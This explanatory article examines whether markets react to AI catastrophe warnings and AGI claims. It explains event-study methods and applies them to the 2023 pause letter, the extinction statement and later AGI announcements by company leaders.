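# Market reactions to AI catastrophe warnings and AGI announcements

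## The claim in dispute and how prices can test it

Market reactions to AI catastrophe warnings and AGI announcements are the moves in share prices, bond yields and private company valuations that accompany public statements about how dangerous or how close very powerful AI is. A catastrophe warning is a statement that advanced AI could cause mass harm, loss of human control or human extinction. An AGI claim is a company leader's statement that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, has arrived, is near or can now be built.

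Many of these statements come from people with a financial stake in AI. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need very large sums from investors. Much of that money goes to chip makers such as Nvidia and to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon) that build and buy data centres. Ever since researchers and executives signed two open warnings in 2023, critics have said that talk of catastrophe raises the value of all these companies. Others, including some shareholders, think it lowers it. Share prices offer a rough way to test these claims.

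### The hype claim and its opponents

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post that accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, supported Coxon and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

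Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk this way are telling the world that their work matters more than anything else and demands unprecedented investment. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio (2026) makes a similar argument based on cost in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. AI is extraordinarily expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors need a reason to believe that the product will justify the outlay. Serazio argues that the claim that AI could end civilisation gives them a strong one, because it implies a very powerful product.

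Neither critic accuses the speakers of lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio, a professor of communication, counts the warnings as part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it. Evidence of sincerity therefore does not settle the dispute. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (The News International, 2026) reports that Amodei has rejected the "doom marketing" charge from critics including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Coxon gave up a job to make the point. Both facts bear on motive, but a warning could raise share prices even if it is sincere, or leave them unchanged even if it is cynical.

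Commentators have suggested two ways that fear could raise an AI company's valuation. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, argued that a company which admits it has built something dangerous also advertises that it has built something advanced, and that investors may pay more for it. Her argument appears in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a TechCrunch discussion, which adds that ordinary investment logic would suggest the opposite effect. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, drew on Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence to describe a second way, in which dangerous models force companies and governments to buy AI to defend themselves, making an optional expense compulsory.

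An older version of the claim concerns regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at the White House that the government license those it trusts to train AI responsibly. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of its rival Stability AI, who called licences "a kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects established firms from newcomers.

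Some of Anthropic's own investors took the opposite view. As the IPO approached, they urged Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how AI makes money, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some people expect the doom talk to backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute other shareholders. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of alarmism ahead of the IPO and called the comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* combines the two positions, arguing that the talk helps the companies sell but that their valuations would collapse if they acted on it and stopped.

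Some professionals don't care about the risk of AI catastrophe. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when Axios asked about the AI apocalypse. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries far more about ordinary operational failures, like the faulty software update that wiped out a large part of CrowdStrike's market value.

### What each view predicts

These views imply different share price moves for different companies on the day of a warning. The table gives the direction of each move relative to the wider market.

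| If this is right | Frontier labs | Chip makers | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signals capability | Up | Up, on expected demand for computing | Up, through cloud sales and stakes in labs |
| Danger forces customers to buy AI for defence | Up | Up | Up |
| Warnings bring licences that protect incumbents | Up | Flat or down, with fewer buyers | Up if they own a leading lab |
| Warnings bring limits or a slower pace | Down | Down, probably the most | Unclear: slower cloud growth, but less to spend |
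| Investors ignore warnings | No unusual move | No unusual move | No unusual move |

Chip makers' share prices are the most informative. Their income depends on how much computing capacity everyone builds, so a credible prospect of slower development should hurt them whatever it does to the labs. Hyperscalers' share prices are the least informative because these companies both pay for the construction and profit from it, so news that lowers their future revenue may also reduce their spending.

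AGI claims are a simpler case. A leader who says that AGI is near suggests that the technology is powerful without also warning that it is dangerous, so the hype claim predicts a plain rise in all three columns. Alternatively, investors may discount such remarks because they have heard many of them from people with shares to sell.

### The event study

Economists test such predictions with an event study, which compares an asset's return around a dated event with the return expected without it. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account. The method relies on markets absorbing news quickly. If they do, a few days of prices are enough to measure an effect that would take years to appear in a company's profits.

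The researcher first fixes the event date and the event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. The window is often the day itself plus the next one, since a statement made after the closing bell can only affect the following day's price. The researcher then chooses an estimation window, a run of earlier days used to estimate how the share normally behaves. MacKinlay mentions 120 trading days as one possibility and uses 250 in a worked example. The estimation window excludes the event days so that the event doesn't distort the estimate of normal behavior.

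On the estimation window the researcher fits a straight line, the market model:

expected return = alpha + beta × market return

Alpha is the share's average daily drift when the market stands still. Beta is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by one percent. The line never fits perfectly, and the standard deviation of the misses, the residual deviation, measures how much the share jumps about for reasons of its own. The abnormal return on the event day is then

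abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

To judge whether an abnormal return is large, researchers divide it by its standard error to get a test statistic. For a single day and a long estimation window, the standard error is close to the standard deviation of the residuals. It is slightly larger because alpha and beta are estimated with error, but the difference shrinks as the window grows. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the test statistic is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen by chance alone about one time in twenty.

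A hypothetical chip maker's stock has an alpha of zero, a beta of 1.5 and a residual standard deviation of 2%. On the day the head of an AI lab warns of human extinction, the market rises 1% and the stock rises 4%. The market model predicts a 1.5% rise, so the abnormal return is 2.5%. Dividing that by the residual standard deviation gives a test statistic of 1.25. Even without a warning, the stock would move at least this far from its expected return, up or down, on roughly one day in five.

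The abnormal return would have to reach 3.92% for the test statistic to pass 1.96, so the share would have to gain 5.42% on a day when the market gained 1%. For a company worth $1 trillion, 3.92% is about $39 billion. A warning could add $30 billion to the value of such a company and the result would still be statistically insignificant.

Averaging over N independent events shrinks the standard error, and therefore the threshold, by a factor of the square root of N. The right-hand columns below come from MacKinlay's calculations of power, which is the chance that a test detects a real effect.

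| Number of events | Average abnormal return needed | Power if the true effect is 1% | Power if the true effect is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.75% | 20% | 61% |
| 10 | 1.24% | 35% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.88% | 61% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.55% | 94% | 100% |

If the share's residual deviation is 2%, a test would miss the effect of a single warning that truly moved the price by 2% about five times in six. A test that pooled twenty such warnings would almost certainly detect it. If the residual deviation were 4%, which is realistic for a volatile share or a window of several days, pooling twenty warnings would give only a 61% chance of detecting the same effect.

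MacKinlay demonstrates the value of averaging with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, sorted by how far the earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. The 189 cases of good news had an average abnormal return of 0.965% on the day of the announcement, with a standard error of 0.104% and a test statistic above 9. Nobody could have detected a move of that size in one company on one day. But the demonstration relied heavily on analysts' forecasts to measure how surprising the earnings were. No comparable consensus forecast exists for what a chief executive will say about extinction, so researchers must judge for themselves how surprising each statement was.

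A warning affects every AI company on the same date, and their shares tend to move together, so ten chip shares on one day are closer to one event than to ten. MacKinlay suggests combining them into a single portfolio and testing that. The market index can also hide part of a warning's effect if it includes the affected companies. Suppose AI companies make up a third of the index and a warning lifts all of them by 3% while other shares don't move. The index then rises 1%, so the market model predicts a 1.5% rise for an AI share with a beta of 1.5, and half of the true effect is counted as "normal" return.

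### Obstacles to a clean test

The argument over AI warnings is often about how one statement affected one company's shares. Lawyers in securities fraud cases face the same problem, because they have to show that a particular statement moved a particular price. They use event studies, which academics designed for many firms or many events, as *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, warn that with a single firm the test has little power and the effects of unrelated news do not average out. They estimated that among the largest tenth of US companies in 2014, a statement had to change the company's market value by nearly $900 million on average before the test could detect it. In turbulent markets, the test can also detect effects that aren't there. EventStudyTools' *Correct Use of Event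 Studies in Securities Litigation* explains that extreme days are more common than the bell curve allows, so noise passes the usual cutoff for a finding more often than it should.

The most obvious problem is other news that arrives at the same time, which economists call confounding news. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, and within the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed for IPOs. Anyone who attributes that fortnight's price moves to the warnings would have to rule out at least two other explanations, the model releases and the IPO filings. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (2015), Brav and Heaton give the example of an observed 4% fall, which might be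 a true effect of 2.5% plus an unrelated fall of 1.5%, or a true effect of 5% partly offset by an unrelated gain of 1%. No formula can separate the two effects, but prices from the minutes after the statement and evidence from similar events at other firms can help.

If investors learn of an announcement early, the price moves early, and a narrow window around the announcement misses the change. Regulation is a well-known example. MacKinlay notes that politicians often debate a rule for months, and prices adjust gradually as adoption grows more likely, so studies of the final decision tend to find little effect. Much the same would apply to a lab leader who calls for legislation in one essay after another.

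*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US bond yields around 30 dates on which labs released major models. Outside experts had tried some of the models beforehand, so Andrews and Farboodi started measuring 30 trading days before each release. A window that long includes a lot of unrelated news, so they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years to see how often chance alone would produce moves as large as the real ones. Few studies of warnings could use this method, because it needs a sizeable list of events chosen without looking at prices.

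The last condition is easy to break. Reporters look for a cause after shares have moved, and a recent warning is a convenient one, while warnings on quiet days go unrecorded. Brav and Heaton worked out a related statistical error. Suppose a statement lowers a share by 2%, but the test only registers falls of more than 2.94%. The test then detects the statement's effect only when chance makes the fall look larger than it was. That cutoff implies a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, so the detected falls would average about 3.9%, nearly double the true effect. Commentary can also go wrong without any test. In 2023, Llewellyn-Smith's *Wall Street robots go long human extinction* set a chart of AI shares outperforming the rest of the market beside that year's extinction statement, but a rally already in progress is not evidence of the statement's effect.

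Even when a statement has an exact date and no other news coincides with it, it may carry several messages. A chief executive might announce that a new model behaved alarmingly in tests, that the company will postpone the next one, and that governments should impose limits. Investors then hear an opinion about danger, along with new information about what AI systems can do, a change in spending plans, and a forecast about policy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward a Better Understanding of Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (2016) lists this problem among the limits of event studies, with a single press release as its example. Comparing companies helps somewhat, since a postponed model should hurt chip makers more than it hurts rival labs. Comparing speakers also helps. A university professor who warns of extinction has no model to postpone, so a price move afterward would be better evidence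 that investors are reacting to the warning itself.

### When prices do not move

The size of reaction one should expect follows from a simple formula:

price change = change in probability × loss if it happens

Suppose investors believe that a legally binding halt to AI training would cut a chip maker's value by 40%, and a warning raises their estimate of the chance of a halt from 5% to 6%. The share price should fall by 0.4%, about a tenth of what a single-day test can detect in the invented example. A single warning would have to raise the probability by nearly ten percentage points to produce a statistically significant fall.

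A flat price therefore has several possible explanations. If investors disbelieve the speaker, the probability does not change. It also does not change if they have known the speaker's views for years, even if they think the danger is real and large. The formula gives zero in both cases, so the day's price cannot distinguish investors who dismiss the risk from those who priced it in long ago. The second term may also be close to zero, because the event would make no difference to what the share is worth compared with other investments. Or capability and regulation may have opposite effects on the price that roughly cancel.

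Extinction would wipe out a shareholder's investment, but it would also wipe out every alternative, so investors who fear it have no obvious asset to flee to. In Andrews and Farboodi's analysis, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out at the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value to someone. If investors come to think extinction more likely, and nothing else changes, both prices fall in the same proportion. An abnormal return measures a share's performance relative to the market, so most of the effect of a pure extinction scare would cancel out. Companies whose profits lie far in the future would still lose more than companies that earn their money now. AI companies mostly belong to the first group, so a scare that investors took literally should lower their abnormal returns, though perhaps not by much.

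A rise in share prices is also ambiguous. Andrews and Farboodi mention hedging as one reason why AI progress might raise share prices. A programmer who expects AI to take over programming might buy AI shares as insurance, and might pay more for them as the outlook for programmers worsened. Frightening news could therefore raise share prices even if no investor had been misled by marketing.

### Why private valuations cannot settle it

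For most of the period since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the dispute, had no publicly traded shares. They had private valuations, which are the company values implied by the share price that buyers and sellers agree on in a funding round or an employee share sale. These valuations are very large and have risen fast, so they can look like evidence for the hype claim.

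An event study needs prices from shortly before and after the event, and a long run of ordinary days for comparison. Funding rounds provide neither. A company and a small group of investors negotiate each round over weeks, typically months after the last one, and the public learns the result later still. There are no daily returns from which to estimate a beta or a residual deviation, and no day on which to look for a reaction. Even for listed shares, infrequent prices make effects much harder to detect. In an example by MacKinlay with 50 securities and a true effect of 1%, the chance of detecting the effect is 94% with daily prices, 35% with weekly prices and 12% with monthly prices.

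A hypothetical lab is worth $60 billion in January and $180 billion in October. In between, its chief executive issues a dozen warnings, the company releases three models, and revenue quadruples. The revenue growth explains the tripled valuation at least as well as the warnings a critic might cite. The investors who set the October price have probably also seen the company's accounts, which must matter more to them than an interview. The price also reflects only the investors who were least bothered by the warnings, because any who were put off stayed out of the round.

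The share prices of listed companies that own part of a lab are a poor substitute for the lab's own share price. If a hyperscaler worth $3 trillion holds a stake worth $100 billion, a 10% jump in the lab's value raises the hyperscaler's value by only a third of one percent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a prospectus that warns of "existential risks to humanity". The company sold them at $83 and they closed the first day at $97.17, a gain of 17%, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning was already public when buyers paid $83, so the gain does not measure the market's reaction to it. A new listing also has no estimation window, the period of earlier trading used to estimate how a share normally moves with the market.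 MacKinlay's fallback is to set alpha to zero and beta to one, which assumes that the share's normal return equals the market's. If the share actually moves twice as much as the market, a 2% market fall produces a 4% fall in the share, and the method counts 2% of that as an abnormal loss even if the company said nothing that day.

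## The two warnings of 2023

Two open warnings, published about two months apart in the spring of 2023, brought the idea of AI catastrophe into mainstream news. The pause letter proposed a specific restraint, and most of its prominent signatories worked outside the leading labs. The heads of those labs signed the extinction statement, which included no specific proposal. If warnings move share prices, these two should have moved them differently.

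### What the signatories wanted

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs were to use the pause to write shared safety rules with independent experts. Other requests included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

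The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market. A chip maker could have kept selling hardware for those products during the pause.

Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio all signed. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest initial donor (Mathews, 2023, *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*), but he no longer had a role there. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. A day later, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found that the companies had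 still said little and that much of the commentary from others was critical.

The one-sentence extinction statement came out on 30 May. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause, licence or law. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. This time they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, mentions executives from Microsoft and Google and notes that none from Meta signed. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

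The extinction statement is the better test of the hype claim, because the people warning about the technology were also raising money to build it. The pause letter is more useful for testing whether investors feared a slowdown. Both were released on days poorly suited to an event study.

### March: two possible dates

The institute's website dates the pause letter to 22 March, but nearly all other sources date its publication to 29 March. Mathews, writing on 30 March, described it as published the day before. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio signed. IR Impact's *Is Elon Musk’s call for a pause on AI the right move?* (2023), written for investor relations professionals, says that the world woke up to the letter on 29 March. If so, US investors could have reacted to it from the start of trading that day.

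The measured reaction depends on the date chosen. Options Analysis Suite's *GOOGL Options History* (2023) lists daily prices for Alphabet, Google's parent company, though these may differ slightly from the official closes. Alphabet gained 0.8% from the close on 21 March to the close on 23 March, which fits the printed date, and 0.1% from the close on 28 March to the close on 30 March, which fits the news coverage. A researcher unsure of the date might use one window from 22 to 30 March and would find a fall of 3.8%.

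Most of that fall came on 27 and 28 March, before the coverage began. The table compares Alphabet with the S&P 500, using index levels from two Associated Press reports, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 3/29/2023* (2023) and *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/31/2023* (2023). The last column shows Alphabet's abnormal return with alpha set to zero and beta set to one, which is its return minus the index's.

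| Trading days | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 and 28 March, before the coverage | −4.2% | 0.0% | −4.2% |
| 29 March | +0.6% | +1.4% | −0.8% |
| 30 March | −0.5% | +0.6% | −1.1% |
| 31 March | +2.3% | +1.4% | +0.8% |

Alphabet, which owns a leading lab, had an abnormal return of −1.9% over 29 and 30 March, well within the usual noise. Its volatility over the previous 20 trading days was about 31% a year, or roughly 2% a day, according to Options Analysis Suite. Even if market-wide movements accounted for half of that variance, the standard deviation of the rest would be about 2% over two days. The abnormal return would then be a little under one standard deviation from zero, about half of what statistical significance requires. Using the Nasdaq, which rose 1.8% on 29 March, as the benchmark instead of the S&P 500 changes that day's abnormal return from −0.8%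 to −1.2%.

Option prices are another measure of the market's reaction. Options cost more when traders expect bigger swings in either direction, so a letter that made a moratorium or some other upheaval seem more likely should have raised their prices. The volatility implied by Alphabet's options was 38.5% on 29 March, its highest of the month. But it had already reached 38.3% the day before, so whatever worried Alphabet's option traders that week predated news of the letter. Implied volatility fell over the two days after 29 March.

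Chip stocks should show the clearest reaction, since a credible pause would have hurt chip makers most. On 29 March the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a widely used index of US-listed chip companies, rose 3.3%. Valetkevitch (2023), in the closing report for Reuters, attributes the rise to ordinary company news. Late the previous day the memory chip maker Micron had described strong prospects for 2025, with AI lifting sales, and its shares rose 7.2%. Randewich (2023), in *Wall Street ends sharply higher with big jump in chips*, adds that the German chip maker Infineon raised its forecasts and gained 6.9%. Around midday the chip index was up 2.3% and Micron more than 6%, while Nvidia, which had far more to lose from a halt to AI training, was up just over 1%. Nvidia's smaller gain is weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because Micron's news was about memory chips and Nvidia had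 no comparable news of its own.

The banking crisis was the other large influence. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed earlier in March, and on Monday 27 March First Citizens BancShares bought what was left of it. By Wednesday the VIX, the usual measure of investors' nervousness, was at its lowest since 8 March. The relief continued on Thursday, when chip shares rose another 1.7%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq leads rally on Wall Street*. Subtracting the market's return removes only some of this effect, because technology shares often respond more strongly than the average share to changes in interest rates and general fear.

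The letter's printed date, 22 March, is no better as an event date, because other news could also explain Nvidia's rise the next day. *Nvidia Surge Boosts Hedge Funds* (Taub, 2023) reports that Nvidia gained 2.7% on 23 March and closed at $271.91. The Dow Jones index rose only 0.2%, so someone using the printed date could conclude that a warning about AI had lifted the leading AI chip maker by 2.5 percentage points more than the market. But technology shares in general did well that day. *Stock Market News for Mar 24, 2023* (Zacks, 2023) attributes their rise to hopes that the Federal Reserve had nearly finished raising interest rates, and to the treasury secretary's comments about protecting bank deposits. It was also the last day of Nvidia's developer conference, which NVIDIA had scheduled for 20 to 23 March. And if the letter was not public until the following week, only people who had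 been asked to sign it could have traded on it.

### May: the week of Nvidia's forecast

The extinction statement has a clear date, but far more competing news surrounded it. After the market closed on 24 May, Nvidia reported quarterly results and a sales forecast that were much better than investors expected. The next day its shares rose 24.4% on more than twice the previous day's trading volume, adding about $185 billion to the company's value. The rise was still the main topic in the market when the statement appeared on Tuesday 30 May. Monday was a public holiday, so only two trading days had passed since the rise.

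The table gives closing moves calculated from StatMuse's price history.

| Company | 25 May | 26 May | 30 May (statement) | 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +24.4% | +2.5% | +3.0% | −5.7% |
| Microsoft | +3.8% | +2.1% | −0.5% | −0.8% |
| Alphabet | +2.2% | +0.9% | −0.6% | −1.0% |

Nvidia's 3% gain on the day of the extinction statement is weak evidence that the statement moved the stock. IBKR Campus (2023) reported before the opening bell that the shares were already up 3.5%, close to the price at which Nvidia would be worth $1 trillion for the first time, and linked the rise to the previous week's results. The shares opened 4.2% above Friday's close, reached about $419 in the prices of the time, well above the trillion-dollar mark, and closed at about $401, just below it. On Wednesday they fell 5.7%, nearly twice Tuesday's gain, and anyone who credits the statement with the rise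 has to find another explanation for the fall.

Over the holiday weekend, the White House and Republican leaders in Congress had also reached a deal to raise the federal debt limit, though Congress still had to pass it. Investors had worried about a default for months. In March, Richard Bernstein Advisors had noted, in a comment included in Randewich's market report, that insuring US government debt for a year cost more than it had during the 2011 standoff.

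A rough calculation subtracts Nvidia's own average daily return instead of using the market model. Over the 17 trading days from 2 to 24 May, that average was 0.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.2%. The abnormal return was 2.7% on 30 May (test statistic about 1.2) and −6.0% on 31 May (test statistic −2.7). Over the two days together it was −3.4%, with a test statistic of about −1. For comparison, the test statistic on 25 May, the day after the forecast, was above 10.

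The estimation window was only seventeen days long and ended just before Nvidia's shares became much more volatile, so the −2.7 overstates how unusual the fall on 31 May was. Even with this low estimate of volatility, the abnormal return on 30 May would have needed to reach about 4.3% to be significant. Nvidia was then worth roughly $970 billion, so the statement could have added $40 billion to its value without producing a significant result.

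Microsoft's and Alphabet's share prices are easier to interpret because neither was in the middle of a historic rally. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, Alphabet owned Google DeepMind, and both companies had executives among the signatories. If investors had taken the warning as an advertisement for what those labs had built, both shares should have risen, and a 3% rise in either would have been easy to notice. Microsoft instead fell 0.5%, an ordinary move for a stock whose daily changes over the week before Nvidia's forecast ranged from a 1.8% fall to a 1.4% rise, according to StatMuse. Alphabet fell 0.6%, also according to StatMuse, which was less than most of its daily moves in the same week.

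The pattern across the three companies also depends on the window. On 30 May alone, Nvidia rose while Alphabet and Microsoft slipped, which fits none of the predictions in the first section. Over two days, Nvidia fell 2.9%, Alphabet 1.6% and Microsoft 1.3%. The two-day falls would fit investors expecting the statement to bring limits on AI that would hurt the chip maker most, but they would also fit people selling some of their Nvidia shares after a 30% gain.

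### No event study of either warning

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the pause letter or the extinction statement, though people have often argued about both. This is probably because two dates give a test very little statistical power, the date of the pause letter is uncertain, and the extinction statement came two trading days after one of the largest single-day gains in value that any company had ever made.

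The closest research does not examine the warnings themselves. Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* summarises a study by Marcin Pietrzak of reports that US-listed companies filed with the regulator between January and May 2023. Of the 59 reports that mentioned ChatGPT, 23 came with a statistically significant abnormal return on the day of filing or the next day. If Pietrzak used the conventional cutoff, chance alone would produce about six. So individual shares often moved when companies filed these reports, in the same months as the two warnings. Some of the reports probably also contained other news, since companies use the same forms to announce their results.

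*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) came closer to the subject of the warnings but did not test it. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, used software to group them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to seven categories of risk, to test whether shares that are sensitive to each kind of news earn different returns. The sample included stories about extinction, and one of the headlines Shen gives as a clear example of AI-risk news concerns a "godfather of AI" who worries about it. But the category for the safety and failures of AI systems got zero weight from every topic, so Shen had no daily series to test for it. The null results for other categories are therefore not evidence about warnings of catastrophe.

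The remaining evidence is anecdotal. On the day the pause letter made the news, Reuters ran a live commentary on US markets. Its seven posts between 9:05 a.m. and the close, collected in Randewich's report, cover home sales, mortgage rates, moving averages, Micron and the safety of Treasury bonds. Neither these posts nor Valetkevitch's closing report mentions the letter. Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading told Valetkevitch that people felt "a little more comfortable with each day that passes" since the bank failures. Professional investors heard about the letter, because Mathews led Fortune's deals newsletter with it the next morning and IR Impact covered it for company executives, but they don't seem to have thought it explained the day's prices. This is weak evidence, since market reporters look for causes among the things that usually move markets, and an open letter about AI was not one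 of those in March 2023.

After the extinction statement in May 2023, CIO Dive reported that the Center for AI Safety had acknowledged that it was hard to voice such concerns while businesses were rushing to adopt AI and large companies' shares rose when they announced AI projects.

### How much a small reaction can show

Few people expected the pause letter to produce a pause. Analytics India Magazine later reported that a six-month pause had been unrealistic, but that signatories considered the letter a success because it had started a public discussion. If investors also thought a pause was unlikely, markets should in theory have barely reacted to the letter.

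At a discount rate of 10% a year, a pause that delayed all of a chip maker's future profits by six months would lower the company's value by about 4.7%. If the letter raised the perceived chance of such a pause from 1% to 3%, the share price should have fallen by less than 0.1%. Some investors may have feared that a short pause would turn into permanent limits. If those limits would have halved the company's value, a two-point rise in their probability would have lowered the share price by 1%. Chip shares rose 3.3% that day, mostly for other reasons, so no test could detect a 1% effect from the letter.

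So the March prices don't show whether investors thought a pause would be harmful, harmless or good for the companies that were already ahead. But they are evidence against the idea that investors suddenly took a moratorium seriously. A rise of 20 percentage points in the perceived chance of limits that severe would have lowered chip makers' share prices by 10%, which would have been visible despite the good news from Micron.

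The extinction statement proposed no policy, so it could have affected markets only by revealing something about the technology or the people who signed. It may have revealed little, because the pause letter had already noted that top AI labs acknowledged profound risks to society, and had quoted OpenAI on the possible need to limit the growth of computing power for new models. Investors who had followed the subject learned in May that the lab leaders would sign a stronger sentence, which was perhaps not enough to change anyone's forecast of Nvidia's sales.

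Warnings may also raise prices slowly, which is harder to test. No single warning would move prices on the day, but a year of them would persuade investors that AI is the most important technology in the world. AI companies' shares did very well in 2023, which is consistent with this, but the rally was well under way before either warning. When Taub wrote on 24 March, Nvidia had already gained 142% from its low of the previous October. The chip index was up 25% for the year by the close on 29 March, the first day most investors could have read the pause letter.

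## Leaders' AGI claims and company valuations, 2023 to 2026

If AGI claims inflate AI companies' value, the shares most exposed to AI should rise when a leader makes such a claim. The table lists prominent claims since 2024 and share moves on the first day with available figures. The list is short and includes only claims that made headlines, so it is not a random sample.

| Date | Claim | New result with it? | Share moves |
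|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | No | Musk's AI company, xAI, had no listed shares |
| 5 January 2025 (Sunday) | Sam Altman: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No | Nvidia +3.4%, Microsoft up, S&P 500 +0.6% |
| 17 September 2025 | Musk: xAI's next model, Grok 5, has a chance of reaching AGI | No | xAI still unlisted |
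| 18 October 2025 (Saturday) | Musk: that chance is 10% and rising | No | xAI still unlisted |
| 23 March 2026 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia: "I think we've achieved AGI" | No | Nvidia −0.3% |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Yes, the GPT-6 Astra model | Microsoft +2.7%, Nvidia +1.8%, S&P 500 +1.1% |
| 6 September 2026 (Sunday) | Huang: AGI has arrived | No, but Astra was three days old | Nvidia −2%, SoftBank +2%, S&P 500 −0.6% |

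### What the leaders actually claimed

Most of the original statements are more guarded than the headlines about them. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman did not say that OpenAI had built AGI, and VentureBeat (2025) noted that his post gave no date for it.

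In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang the narrower question of when an AI system could start, grow and run a successful technology company. Keegan's *Jensen Huang: We have achieved AGI now... sort of* reports that Huang said "now" and then hedged. According to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell*, Huang would count an AI that built a viral app, earned a billion dollars and then shut down. Researchers use stricter tests, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, pointed to recent papers that concluded nobody had achieved AGI and proposed new ways to measure it.

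Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might later see the Astra model as the arrival of AGI, and that users could decide for themselves. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

Musk's forecasts are more specific but have a poor record. When he predicted in April 2024 that AI would overtake any single human by about the end of 2025, Fortune (2024) warned that such forecasts are often premature, especially for products Musk is trying to sell. By September 2025, Musk was saying only that Grok 5 had a chance of reaching AGI and that he had "never thought that before", as quoted in TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025). A month later, according to TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk says grok 5 has a 10% chance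 of achieving AGI*, he put the chance at 10% but also said that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which contradicts the 10% estimate and leaves investors without a consistent forecast.

The vagueness matters for prices. An analyst who hears that a chip maker has sold twice as many chips can update a sales figure, but it is much less obvious which figure to update on hearing that we are in the AGI era.

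### January 2025: a blog post and a record close

At first sight, Altman's post fits the hype story better than any other claim. On Monday 6 January, the first trading day after it appeared, Nvidia closed at a record $149.43. Bloomingbit reports gains of 0.55% for the S&P 500 and 1.24% for the Nasdaq, and all seven of the largest US technology companies rose, including Microsoft. Nvidia's abnormal return was 2.9% assuming a beta of 1, or 2.6% assuming a beta of 1.5.

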